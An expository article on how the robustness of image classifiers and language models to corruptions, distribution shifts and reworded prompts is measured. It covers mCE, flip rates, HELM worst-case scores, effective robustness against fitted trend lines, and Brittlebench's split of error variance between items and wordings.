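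The choice of baseline classifier for mCE is arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong would work, in which case mCE would be the average error. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula without specifying a baseline. Two published mCE values are therefore comparable only if they use the same baseline.

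The relative corruption error subtracts each classifier's error on clean photographs before dividing. If E(f, clean) is that error, then

relative CE(f, c) = [sum over s of (E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean))] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The average over corruptions is the relative mCE. It compares the accuracy drops of two classifiers, whereas mCE compares their total errors.

ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, scored 76.7 on mCE, a clear improvement on AlexNet's 100. Its relative mCE was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. We can see how both results are possible by comparing the networks' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's error for each corruption, and multiplying it by ResNet-50's score for that corruption gives ResNet-50's error to within rounding.

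| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted photographs | 21.1% | about 39% |
| Accuracy drop | 35.4 points | about 37 points |
| Relative drop | 63% | about 49% |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 was about 20 points more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs and 18 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Its mCE was lower because it made far fewer errors on corrupted photographs, but the gap between its clean and corrupted accuracy was almost the same as AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement and that robustness "in itself" had barely changed.

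That conclusion depends on measuring the drop by subtraction. AlexNet kept 37% of its clean accuracy under corruption and ResNet-50 kept about 51%, so ResNet-50 was more robust by the relative drop. AlexNet got only 21% of corrupted photographs right, so it could not have lost many more points. Neither subtracting nor dividing is the correct way to allow for different starting accuracies. A third option, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy on the transformed test set with the accuracy expected from its performance on the original data.

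Single corruptions can give odder results. Under JPEG compression, VGG-11, a network from 2014, made as many errors as AlexNet, so its corruption error was 100, but its relative corruption error was 174. The two scores differ only because VGG-11 had a lower error on clean photographs, 31.0% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its error rose more under compression.

Dividing by AlexNet's drop also gives extra weight to corruptions that barely affected AlexNet. AlexNet's accuracy fell only 17 points under JPEG compression, so a network that loses more gets a large ratio. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a relative error of 229 on JPEG compression and a relative mCE of 117.9. Without JPEG compression, its relative mCE would have been about 110.

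Later networks improved on relative mCE. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, with an error of 25.6%, but it scored 73.4 on mCE and 92.8 on relative mCE. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) compares two networks of the same design, one trained only on ImageNet and the other trained on about a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet. The extra pictures raised clean accuracy from 79.3% to 82.2%, lowered mCE from 66.6 to 51.7 and lowered relative mCE from 91.1 to 65.6. Clean accuracy rose by only three points, so it can't explain most of the gain in robustness.

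Wang and colleagues tested a wide range of networks and found that corruption robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the network or its training set. They judged the gains from very large models negligible relative to the extra computation.

### Counting changed answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how often a classifier changes its mind, using a companion set called ImageNet-P. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different answers:

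FP = the share of all pairs (frame j − 1, frame j) for which f(frame j) ≠ f(frame j − 1)

ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture was gradually rescaled. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each such flip probability by AlexNet's and average over ten types of change to get a mean flip rate. ResNet-50 scored 58.0, and AlexNet again scored 100. By this measure ResNet-50 was far more stable than AlexNet, although its relative mCE had suggested no progress.

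Corruption error and flip rate can rank two networks differently. ResNet-18 had a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than VGG-19, 84.7 against 88.9, but a higher mean flip rate, 72.8 against 66.9.

Comparing neighbouring frames gives a good score to a classifier that goes wrong early and stays wrong. If it switches from the right answer to a wrong one at the second of 31 frames and keeps that answer, it flips once in 30 comparisons, a flip probability of 3.3%. Comparing every later frame with the clean photograph would give 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the clean photograph for random noise, because successive noisy frames do not form a gradual progression.

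Some other work uses "flip" more narrowly. Aditi's any-flip rate, (L + G)/N, counts only changes between right and wrong. This rate is 15% for model A in the worked example. A may also have swapped one wrong answer for another on some of its 150 missed items, so the share of items on which its answer changed could be anywhere from 15% to 30%. The two measures are equal on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

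### Requiring every version to be right

Tests of language models often include several alterations of each item. An evaluator can average over them, as mCE does, or give credit only when the model gets every version right. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, chose the stricter rule for HELM, a benchmark that covers 30 language models. If T₁ to Tₖ are the transformations, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its correct answer and m is the mark for one answer, then

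robustness = (1/n) × sum over i of [the lowest value of m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over all j]

HELM scores each item by the model's worst result across a fixed list of versions, and doesn't search for changes that would make the model fail. When answers are marked right or wrong, the model gets credit for an item only if it answers every version correctly. The list always includes the unaltered original, so a model's robustness can't exceed its accuracy on the original data. The alterations are mild, such as changes of capitalisation and common misspellings.

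A model's robustness score can be far below its original score. TNLG v2 is a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. It had the third-best score on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about summaries of books and film scripts, with 72.6%, but its robustness score was 38.9%. The task uses F1, which measures word overlap, so a model can lose part of a mark if it words its answer differently after an alteration. Some of the fall may therefore come from changed phrasing rather than a failure to understand the question.

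Liang and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and robustness across models. Some of that correlation comes from how the robustness score is defined. The score is worst-case accuracy, which equals original accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct under every alteration. If that share were the same for all 30 models, their robustness scores would be proportional to their accuracy.

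"Worst-case" can also refer to accuracy on the alteration that lowers accuracy the most, which is a more lenient measure than the share of items the model gets right under every alteration. If a model gets 90% of items right under typing errors and 90% under changed capitals, but fails on different items each time, its accuracy on the worst alteration is 90%, but it gets only 80% of items right under both.

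HELM's stricter score can only fall or stay the same as the evaluator adds versions. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each version right, it gets all of four versions right 81% of the time, all of ten 60% of the time, and all of 24 versions 29% of the time. A worst-case score of 60% could therefore come from a very accurate model tested on ten versions or a mediocre one tested on two, so readers need to know the number of versions to interpret it.

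Failures tend to cluster on the same items, because an ambiguous or difficult item often causes errors in every version. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) measured how much this raises consistency in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine models 100 items from each of six datasets, with each item in 24 forms that varied the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, stray characters and sampling randomness. On the IMDb film reviews, average accuracy was between 95% and 97%. The models gave the same answer in all 24 forms for 81% to 94% of reviews, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if failures were independent.

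These figures count a review as consistent even if the model was wrong on all 24 forms of it. A model with an average accuracy of at least 95% can be wrong on every form of at most 5% of reviews, so even the least consistent model must have been right on all 24 forms of at least about 76% of reviews.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how their failures are distributed across questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point. The larger model gave the same answer in all 24 forms for 78% of questions, and the smaller one for 56%. With 100 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points, but a 22-point difference is unlikely to be chance. Averaging accuracy over the 24 forms would have hidden this difference.

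The strongest current models still score lower under an all-versions rule, even on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that are simple for people and grouped them into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently.

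Kelly and colleagues also report a reliability gap, which is the share of families in which the model succeeds at least once minus the share in which it succeeds every time. Across 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. With one original and one altered version, the gap is (R + L + G)/N − R/N = (L + G)/N, which is Aditi's any-flip rate. It is 15 points for model A and 16 for model B. A looks much steadier when measured by accuracy drop (5 points versus 14), mostly because its 50 gained items offset half of its losses.

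## Robustness beyond what original accuracy predicts

A more accurate model tends to score higher on both the original items and the altered ones. If a new image classifier beats an old one on blurred photographs, it may cope better with blur, or it may recognise more objects in any conditions. Original accuracy is therefore a confounder, and a training method that only improves accuracy can appear to improve robustness. Subtracting one accuracy from the other, or dividing them, is meant to correct for this, but the two calculations led to opposite conclusions about AlexNet and ResNet-50.

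Taori and colleagues looked at how much accuracy ordinary models usually keep under a distribution shift, given their original accuracy, and asked whether a particular model keeps more. Their reference group was 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, none designed for robustness or trained on other data. They tested these models on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. All 78 scored lower on the new photographs, but their ImageNet accuracy predicted their ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly.

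Let acc₁(f) be the original accuracy of model f and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the second test set. Let β(x) be the second accuracy that the reference group's trend predicts for a model with original accuracy x. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the predicted value:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero, however large its accuracy drop. One of the best results on ImageNetV2 came from EfficientNet-L2, a network also trained on 300 million photographs held by Google. The trend predicts a drop of 8.6 points for a model with 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet, as EfficientNet-L2 had. Its accuracy dropped 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

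The second test set can also be a transformed copy of the first. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same collection of models scored 76.1% on ImageNet and averaged 41.6% over 38 kinds of image corruption. Another ResNet-50, trained on images distorted with two methods called DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 75.8% on ImageNet and averaged 58.3% over the corruptions. Because the two networks have nearly the same accuracy on clean photographs, any sensible baseline predicts nearly the same accuracy on corrupted ones, so the second network's 17-point lead is a gain in robustness.

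### The scale of the line

Few models match as neatly as those two, so the baseline usually has to come from a fitted line. Taori and colleagues didn't fit it to the percentages themselves. They first converted each accuracy p to a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a right answer, which are 4 to 1 at 80% and 9 to 1 at 90%. The logit is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%, so it spreads out accuracies near 100%. A five-point fall from 60% to 55% raises the number of errors by an eighth, from 40 to 45 per hundred items, and lowers the logit by 0.20. A five-point fall from 99% to 94% multiplies the errors by six, from 1 to 6 per hundred, and lowers the logit by 1.84.

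The baseline is a straight line on this scale, with slope w and intercept b:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

A straight line fitted to raw percentages could predict an accuracy above 100% or below zero. The logit avoids this, but Taori and colleagues used it mainly because it gave the best linear fits. Other researchers use the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), which has nearly the same shape. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so the probit of 80% is 0.84 and that of 90% is 1.28.

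AlexNet and ResNet-50 lost similar amounts of accuracy under corruption when measured on the logit scale. AlexNet fell from 56.5% on clean photographs to 21.1% on corrupted ones, a drop of 1.58 logits. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to about 39%, a drop of about 1.61. If ordinary networks follow a line with a slope of 1 on this scale, ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted photographs is about what AlexNet's result predicts, given ResNet-50's clean accuracy. That supports Hendrycks and Dietterich's view that robustness had barely changed. But two networks cannot establish the slope, and a different slope would lead to a different conclusion.

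### Models A and B against a baseline

Model A from the worked example scored 80% on the original items and 75% on the altered ones, and model B scored 90% and 76%. Suppose ordinary models follow a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4. (These numbers are invented.) This intercept multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.67.

| | Original accuracy | Logit | Logit minus 0.4 | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
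|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1.386 | 0.986 | 72.8% | 75% | +2.2 points |
| Model B | 90% | 2.197 | 1.797 | 85.8% | 76% | −9.8 points |

Model B, which has 90% accuracy on the original data, gets more altered items right than model A, which has 80%, but far fewer than a typical model with 90% original accuracy. Model A does slightly better on the altered items than a typical model with 80% original accuracy.

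The order of the two models is more reliable than the signs of their scores. A scores higher than B on any baseline whose prediction for a 90% model is more than one point above its prediction for an 80% model. But whether A's score is positive depends on the intercept. If the intercept were −0.2, the predictions would rise to 76.6% and about 88%, and A would score −1.6. With only 1,000 items, A's score also has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, even if the line is known exactly. A is therefore indistinguishable from an ordinary model, while B is clearly below the line.

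### Robust for its accuracy, but worse

A training method can raise effective robustness by making a model less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity for any change to a model that is meant to make it more robust. If f is the model without the change and f′ is the model with it, the relative robustness of f′ is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If some training method turned B into A, effective robustness would rise by 12 points, but relative robustness would be −1, since the model would get fewer of the altered items right. Training a model for longer, by contrast, may improve both accuracies and move it along the line, which gives positive relative robustness but no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues want a useful intervention to improve both measures. A gain in effective robustness shows that the intervention did something other than add general accuracy,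 and a gain in relative robustness shows that the user is better off.

Networks trained to resist attacks show why effective and relative robustness should both be reported. Taori and colleagues tested such networks on short runs of nearly identical video frames, counting a run as correct only if the network got every frame right. On one of the two video collections, versions of ResNet-50 trained this way had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy dropped less than expected between single frames and whole runs, but their single-frame accuracy was so much lower that an ordinary ResNet-50 still got more runs right.

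In an extreme case, effective robustness can rise without any training. A ten-class classifier on the invented baseline scores 90% on the original test set and 85.8% on the transformed one. If each of its answers has a 50% chance of being replaced with a random guess, the two accuracies fall to 50% and 47.9%. The baseline predicts only 40.1% for a model with an original accuracy of 50%, so the guessing raises effective robustness from zero to 7.8 points. Relative robustness is −37.9 points. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes this trick as a way to build a model that lies above the line. It works because mixing in guesses moves a model along a straight line when accuracies are plotted as percentages, while the baseline is curved on that plot.

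### How many shifts give a line

Miller and colleagues used more than 3,000 trained models to test whether the trend on ImageNet was specific to that dataset or to the kind of network usually trained on it. The models ranged from deep networks to much older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new image the label of the most similar training images. For each pair of test sets, the researchers trained a varied group of models on the original data, measured their accuracy on both test sets, and plotted one accuracy against the other on probit axes.

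Many of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows selected results. R² is the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Original data | Second test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, same collection procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
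| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, taken from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
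| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The line also held when Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, stopped training early, or used as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each change altered both accuracies, but on CIFAR-10.2 the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. A half-trained deep network and a fully trained older method with the same original accuracy had almost the same accuracy on the new photographs.

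Miller and colleagues conjectured that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (another repeat of the collection procedure), every model trained only to minimise its errors on the original training data should fall within one percentage point of the curve. If they are right, anyone choosing among such models can pick the one with the best original accuracy and ignore accuracy on the shifted data. To support a claim that a new method improves robustness, a developer would have to show a model above the curve.

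### Why ordinary models might fall on a line

Earlier theory limited how far the two accuracies could differ, depending on how different the two datasets were. Any pattern was possible within those limits, so the theory did not predict a linear relationship. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which the relationship must be linear.

Suppose that each item is a list of d numbers, x, and that its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the original data, x follows a normal distribution centred on yμ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

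μ′ = aμ + bΔ and σ′ = cσ

Here a, b and c are fixed positive numbers, and Δ is a direction chosen at random. A linear classifier multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If θ is its list of weights, its original accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Replacing μ and σ with their shifted values gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/(cσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

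The first term is a straight line on the probit scale, and its slope a/c depends only on the data. The second term differs between classifiers, because it depends on the angle between the weights and the random direction Δ. When d is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so this term almost vanishes. Theorem 1 makes the claim exact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

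|Φ⁻¹(acc₂) − (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)| ≤ (b/(cσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Miller and colleagues simulated the setting with 100,000 dimensions and a slope of 0.7. With that slope, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original data is predicted to have 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 80% to have 72.2%. The results for linear classifiers lay on the predicted line, as did those for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

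Real photographs don't form two round clouds of points, so the theorem doesn't explain the results on CIFAR-10. It does show which assumptions the line requires. First, the weights must not depend on the direction of the shift. An attacker who knows the weights breaks this condition by choosing the worst direction for them. A developer can also break it, in a way that helps the model, by pretraining on other data that happen to contain information about the shift. Second, the shift must preserve the shape of the data's spread, an assumption that led to an experiment.

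### Where the line fails

Adding independent random noise to every pixel gives one of the worst fits between original and transformed accuracy on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the data vary much more in some directions than in others. Independent noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, which changes the shape of the spread. Miller and colleagues compared it with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with the independent noise and 0.93 with the matched noise, as the theory had suggested.

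A paper that reports effective robustness on a transformed test set should also report how closely the reference models follow the trend line. Under fog, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's original accuracy almost determines its transformed accuracy, so a model two points above the line is unusual. Under plain noise, ordinary models scatter so widely that a two-point gap means little. The problem may be smaller for larger photographs, because Miller and colleagues found a straighter trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for each corruption.

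Original accuracy can also fail to predict accuracy under natural shifts. Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour. Among models that scored 95% on images from the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and neither did pretraining on ImageNet. Heavily distorting the training images reduced it. One possible cause is that many of the images come from the same slide or hospital and resemble one another, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than images.

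Choosing test items because one model misclassified them puts a bend in the line relating original accuracy to accuracy on the new test set, rather than adding scatter around it. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They had to fit a separate line on each side of the bend, because a single line would have made many of the best ordinary models look remarkably robust.

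### Which models set the line

Effective robustness is measured relative to a reference group of models. Taori and colleagues left models with extra training data or special defences out of this group. Including them would have moved the fitted line towards those models and lowered their effective robustness. Excluding them is defensible when the aim is to test whether a defence improves on ordinary training, but the choice has to be stated because "ordinary" has no fixed meaning.

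On the satellite images, the same line related accuracy on the original and shifted test sets for networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which may help with cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

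They also tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without any further training. Nothing in these classifiers' training favoured the original test set over its replication, and their accuracies on the two sets were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the replication was still lower, so part of the usual drop comes from the new photographs being harder for current methods. The rest probably comes from training on the original data. The line therefore corrects partly for an effect that is absent in models that never trained on the original data.

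*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of original test set can reverse which models look more robust. It compared CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures and classify an image by matching it to a description of each class. Some were trained on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The second test set was always ImageNetV2. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. With accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures there instead, the ImageNet models lay mostly above. Each group looked more robust when the original test came from the other group's training data, because it scored lower on that test and the line therefore predicted lower accuracy on ImageNetV2.

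Their remedy is to use both tests. If x is a model's accuracy on the first and y its accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes a plane:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Shi and colleagues applied this method to models trained on LAION, another large collection of captioned pictures. Averaged over four shifted test sets, these models had an effective robustness of 6.0 points when the baseline used only ImageNet accuracy, and 0.0 when it used accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION test sets. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, using both raised the R² of the baseline's fit from 0.22 to 0.98.

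Adding a second variable always improves a fit to the same models, so the rise in R² is not enough evidence by itself. Downloaded models that were not used in the fitting provide better evidence. For CLIP models trained on LAION, adding the variable reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, though these models still scored 7.5 points above the fitted plane on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models generally do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This looks right in general, but the ImageNet-R result suggests that it does not hold for every test set.

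Someone who needs to classify paintings may not care about this correction. If a LAION model recognises more of them than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, it is the better choice, whatever the reason. But the plane explains that advantage by the training data rather than by a general ability to withstand change, so the advantage may not extend to kinds of image that the training data did not cover.

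The remedy also requires a test set that matches each model's training data. Shi and colleagues point out that this rules out models whose developers keep the data private. The remedy assumes that the original test sets resemble one another more than they resemble the shifted ones, and that the shifted images are still new to a model trained on much of the web.

### When better models do worse

Models with higher accuracy on the original data can have lower accuracy on other data, the opposite of what a line with a positive slope implies. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found this inverse relationship in several real-world datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified conditions that can produce it in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

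A model can become less robust when its training data contain both wrong labels and nuisance features, which are details unrelated to the right answer. To memorise a wrongly labelled image, the model has to rely on an irrelevant detail that sets the image apart, such as a patch of cloud in a satellite picture. This may lower accuracy only slightly on new items from the same source, but it does more harm when a shift in the data alters those details.

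Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images in which the type of object was artificially correlated with the region of the world. They trained more than 400 networks, and in some runs gave each training image a wrong label with a probability of 0.5. They then tested the networks on the standard shifted test set, which lacked the artificial correlation. When the training labels were clean, networks with higher original accuracy also did better on the shifted images. When the labels were noisy and the networks had memorised all of them, those with higher original accuracy did worse on the shifted images. If training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised them all, the trend stayed positive but was weaker. The correlation between object and region did not reverse the trend without the noise.

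Their theorem covers linear classifiers and shifts that affect only nuisance features. For an item that the classifier originally labels correctly as positive, the probability of an error after the shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it puts on them. The shift pushes against those weights with average strength γ and spread σ. C is the classifier's highest total for any item it labels positive. The bound applies when C is at most kτγ, so that the shift can outweigh even the highest total. As k grows with the other quantities fixed, Γ grows and an error becomes almost certain.

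More training data does not always improve shifted accuracy. At a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger training set contains more wrong labels for a model to memorise. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, original accuracy rose with the size of the training set while shifted accuracy fell. The simulated conditions were deliberately harsh, and the many good fits in *Accuracy on the Line* show that they do not hold everywhere. But because shifted accuracy can fall as original accuracy rises, nobody can assume the direction of the trend before plotting it.

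Models' original and shifted accuracy can also be positively correlated on a whole shifted test set but negatively correlated on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for large groups of items on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. One set contained 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not trained on. The correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the set). In a test of classifying online comments as toxic or not, they found such a group containing 25,000 of the 52,823 comments.

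An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation may well find one by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the items with one set of models and measuring the correlation with others. Random groups of items kept the positive trend, and groups of the most frequently misclassified items showed only a weak one. The search also found little in one collection of drawings and photographs, where the largest group with a negative correlation was 6% of the items. The effect is therefore real in some datasets. The X-ray group was also recognisable, because it had more patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs. A hospital with many such patients could end up with a worse model by choosing the one with the best overall score.

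Researchers often use shifted test sets to check whether a model relies on shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a tight positive line between models' original and shifted accuracy is evidence that the test set cannot expose shortcuts. A shift exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working, for example because the cows are now on a beach. Models that rely on it more then lose more accuracy, and the positive line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks in the paper's audit still showed a tight line.

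Effective robustness requires a tight line relating original and shifted accuracy to establish what accuracy to expect, but the tests most likely to reveal reliance on shortcuts are those without one. The score is still useful for checking whether, on a particular shift, a training method does more than raise accuracy on the original data. However, a score near zero on a benchmark with a tight line is poor evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

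### Language models

The method needs many models trained on the same known data, and a reference group of ordinary models. Developers of the leading language models rarely provide either. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines the equivalent trend for language models. Instead of accuracy, they compared each model's loss (how poorly it predicts the correct text) on one dataset with its loss on another. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture had little effect.

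The image results suggest that two language models with different training data may belong on different lines. As with image models, a gap between them may then reflect the data rather than any difference in how they handle changed inputs. An evaluator who doesn't know the training data cannot apply the correction that Shi and colleagues propose.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares how much altered text raises the loss of language models from several families, after adjusting for their loss on the original text. The adjusted differences do not support a uniform ranking of the families. The order of the alterations by severity depends on the measure and is only partly consistent across models.

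Ashury-Tahan and colleagues need no reference models, because they compare a model's consistency with the consistency its own average accuracy would produce if its failures were independent. On BoolQ, models exceeded this baseline by an average of 62.9 points, and Llama 4 Scout exceeded it by 70.4. This method avoids the problem of private training data, but its baseline is easy to exceed, since even an unremarkable model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

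Comparing two models with equal original scores requires no fitted line. Any baseline predicts the same transformed score for both, so the difference between their actual transformed scores equals the difference in their effective robustness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tests ten leading language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, with and without controlled alterations to the interaction. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unaltered tasks of one benchmark, APEX-Agents, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much under alteration.

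The comparison is still rough, because the benchmark contributed only 25 tasks. If each task counts as passed or failed, a score of 64 means 16 passes, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Two models with the same score could therefore differ considerably in underlying ability, which may explain some of the difference in how far their scores fall. Altering each task in 12 ways gives 300 altered runs per model, but they are all versions of the same 25 tasks. *AgentPerturb* also fits lines that relate robustness to capability, but with ten models from seven developers, these lines are better at describing the sample than at predicting the score of another model.

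## How far language models' scores move when questions are reworded

Evaluators who cannot calculate effective robustness for a language model can study the model on its own by giving it several wordings of each question. Questions it fails in every wording are too hard for it, while questions it gets right in only some wordings show that the wording affects its answers. Accuracy on a single wording cannot separate these two kinds of error.

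### Splitting the errors between items and wordings

*Brittlebench*, which a team led from Meta posted in March 2026 and revised in October, separates them by splitting a variance in two. Let Y be 1 when the model answers an item correctly in a given wording and 0 when it does not. Then

Var(Y) = Var over items of (the average of Y over wordings) + average over items of (the variance of Y over wordings)

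The first part is large when some items are easy for the model and others hard, and the second is large when the same item gets different marks in different wordings. If pᵢ is the share of item i's wordings that the model gets right and p is its overall accuracy, the formula becomes

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The wording share is the wording part divided by the total. To get one figure for a model tested on several benchmarks, the researchers divide the sum of the wording parts by the sum of the totals.

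Suppose models C and D each answer four items in four wordings and get 12 of the 16 answers right.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy | Item part | Wording part | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0% |
| Model D | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 100% |

C and D both have a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. C always misses the same item, so all of its variance is between items. D misses each item in one wording, so all of its variance is between wordings of the same item. Worst-case accuracy is 75% for C and zero for D.

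The wording share can be the same whether or not one wording is harder than the others. It is 100% if D misses all four items in the third wording, which makes D's accuracy zero in that wording and 100% in the other three. It is also 100% if D misses a different item in each wording, which makes its accuracy 75% in all four, so rewording produces no accuracy drop.

A model with 80% accuracy has a total variance of 0.16. If wording accounts for half of that variance, the wording part is 0.08. With many wordings per question, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question receive different marks is twice the wording part, or about 16% for this model.

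Some of that disagreement may arise because language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same text differently on different runs. The full formula has a third part for this variation, which an evaluator can estimate only by running each wording several times. *Brittlebench* ran each wording once, so its wording part includes any such variation. It therefore treats that part as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

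### What fifteen alterations did to eight models

The main *Brittlebench* results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (57 school and professional subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The open-weight models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three versions of Meta's Llama.

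The 15 alterations fall into four groups. Six change words or spacing, for example with typing errors or split words. Three pad the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Three add material, such as a persona or an emotional plea, and three paraphrase the question.

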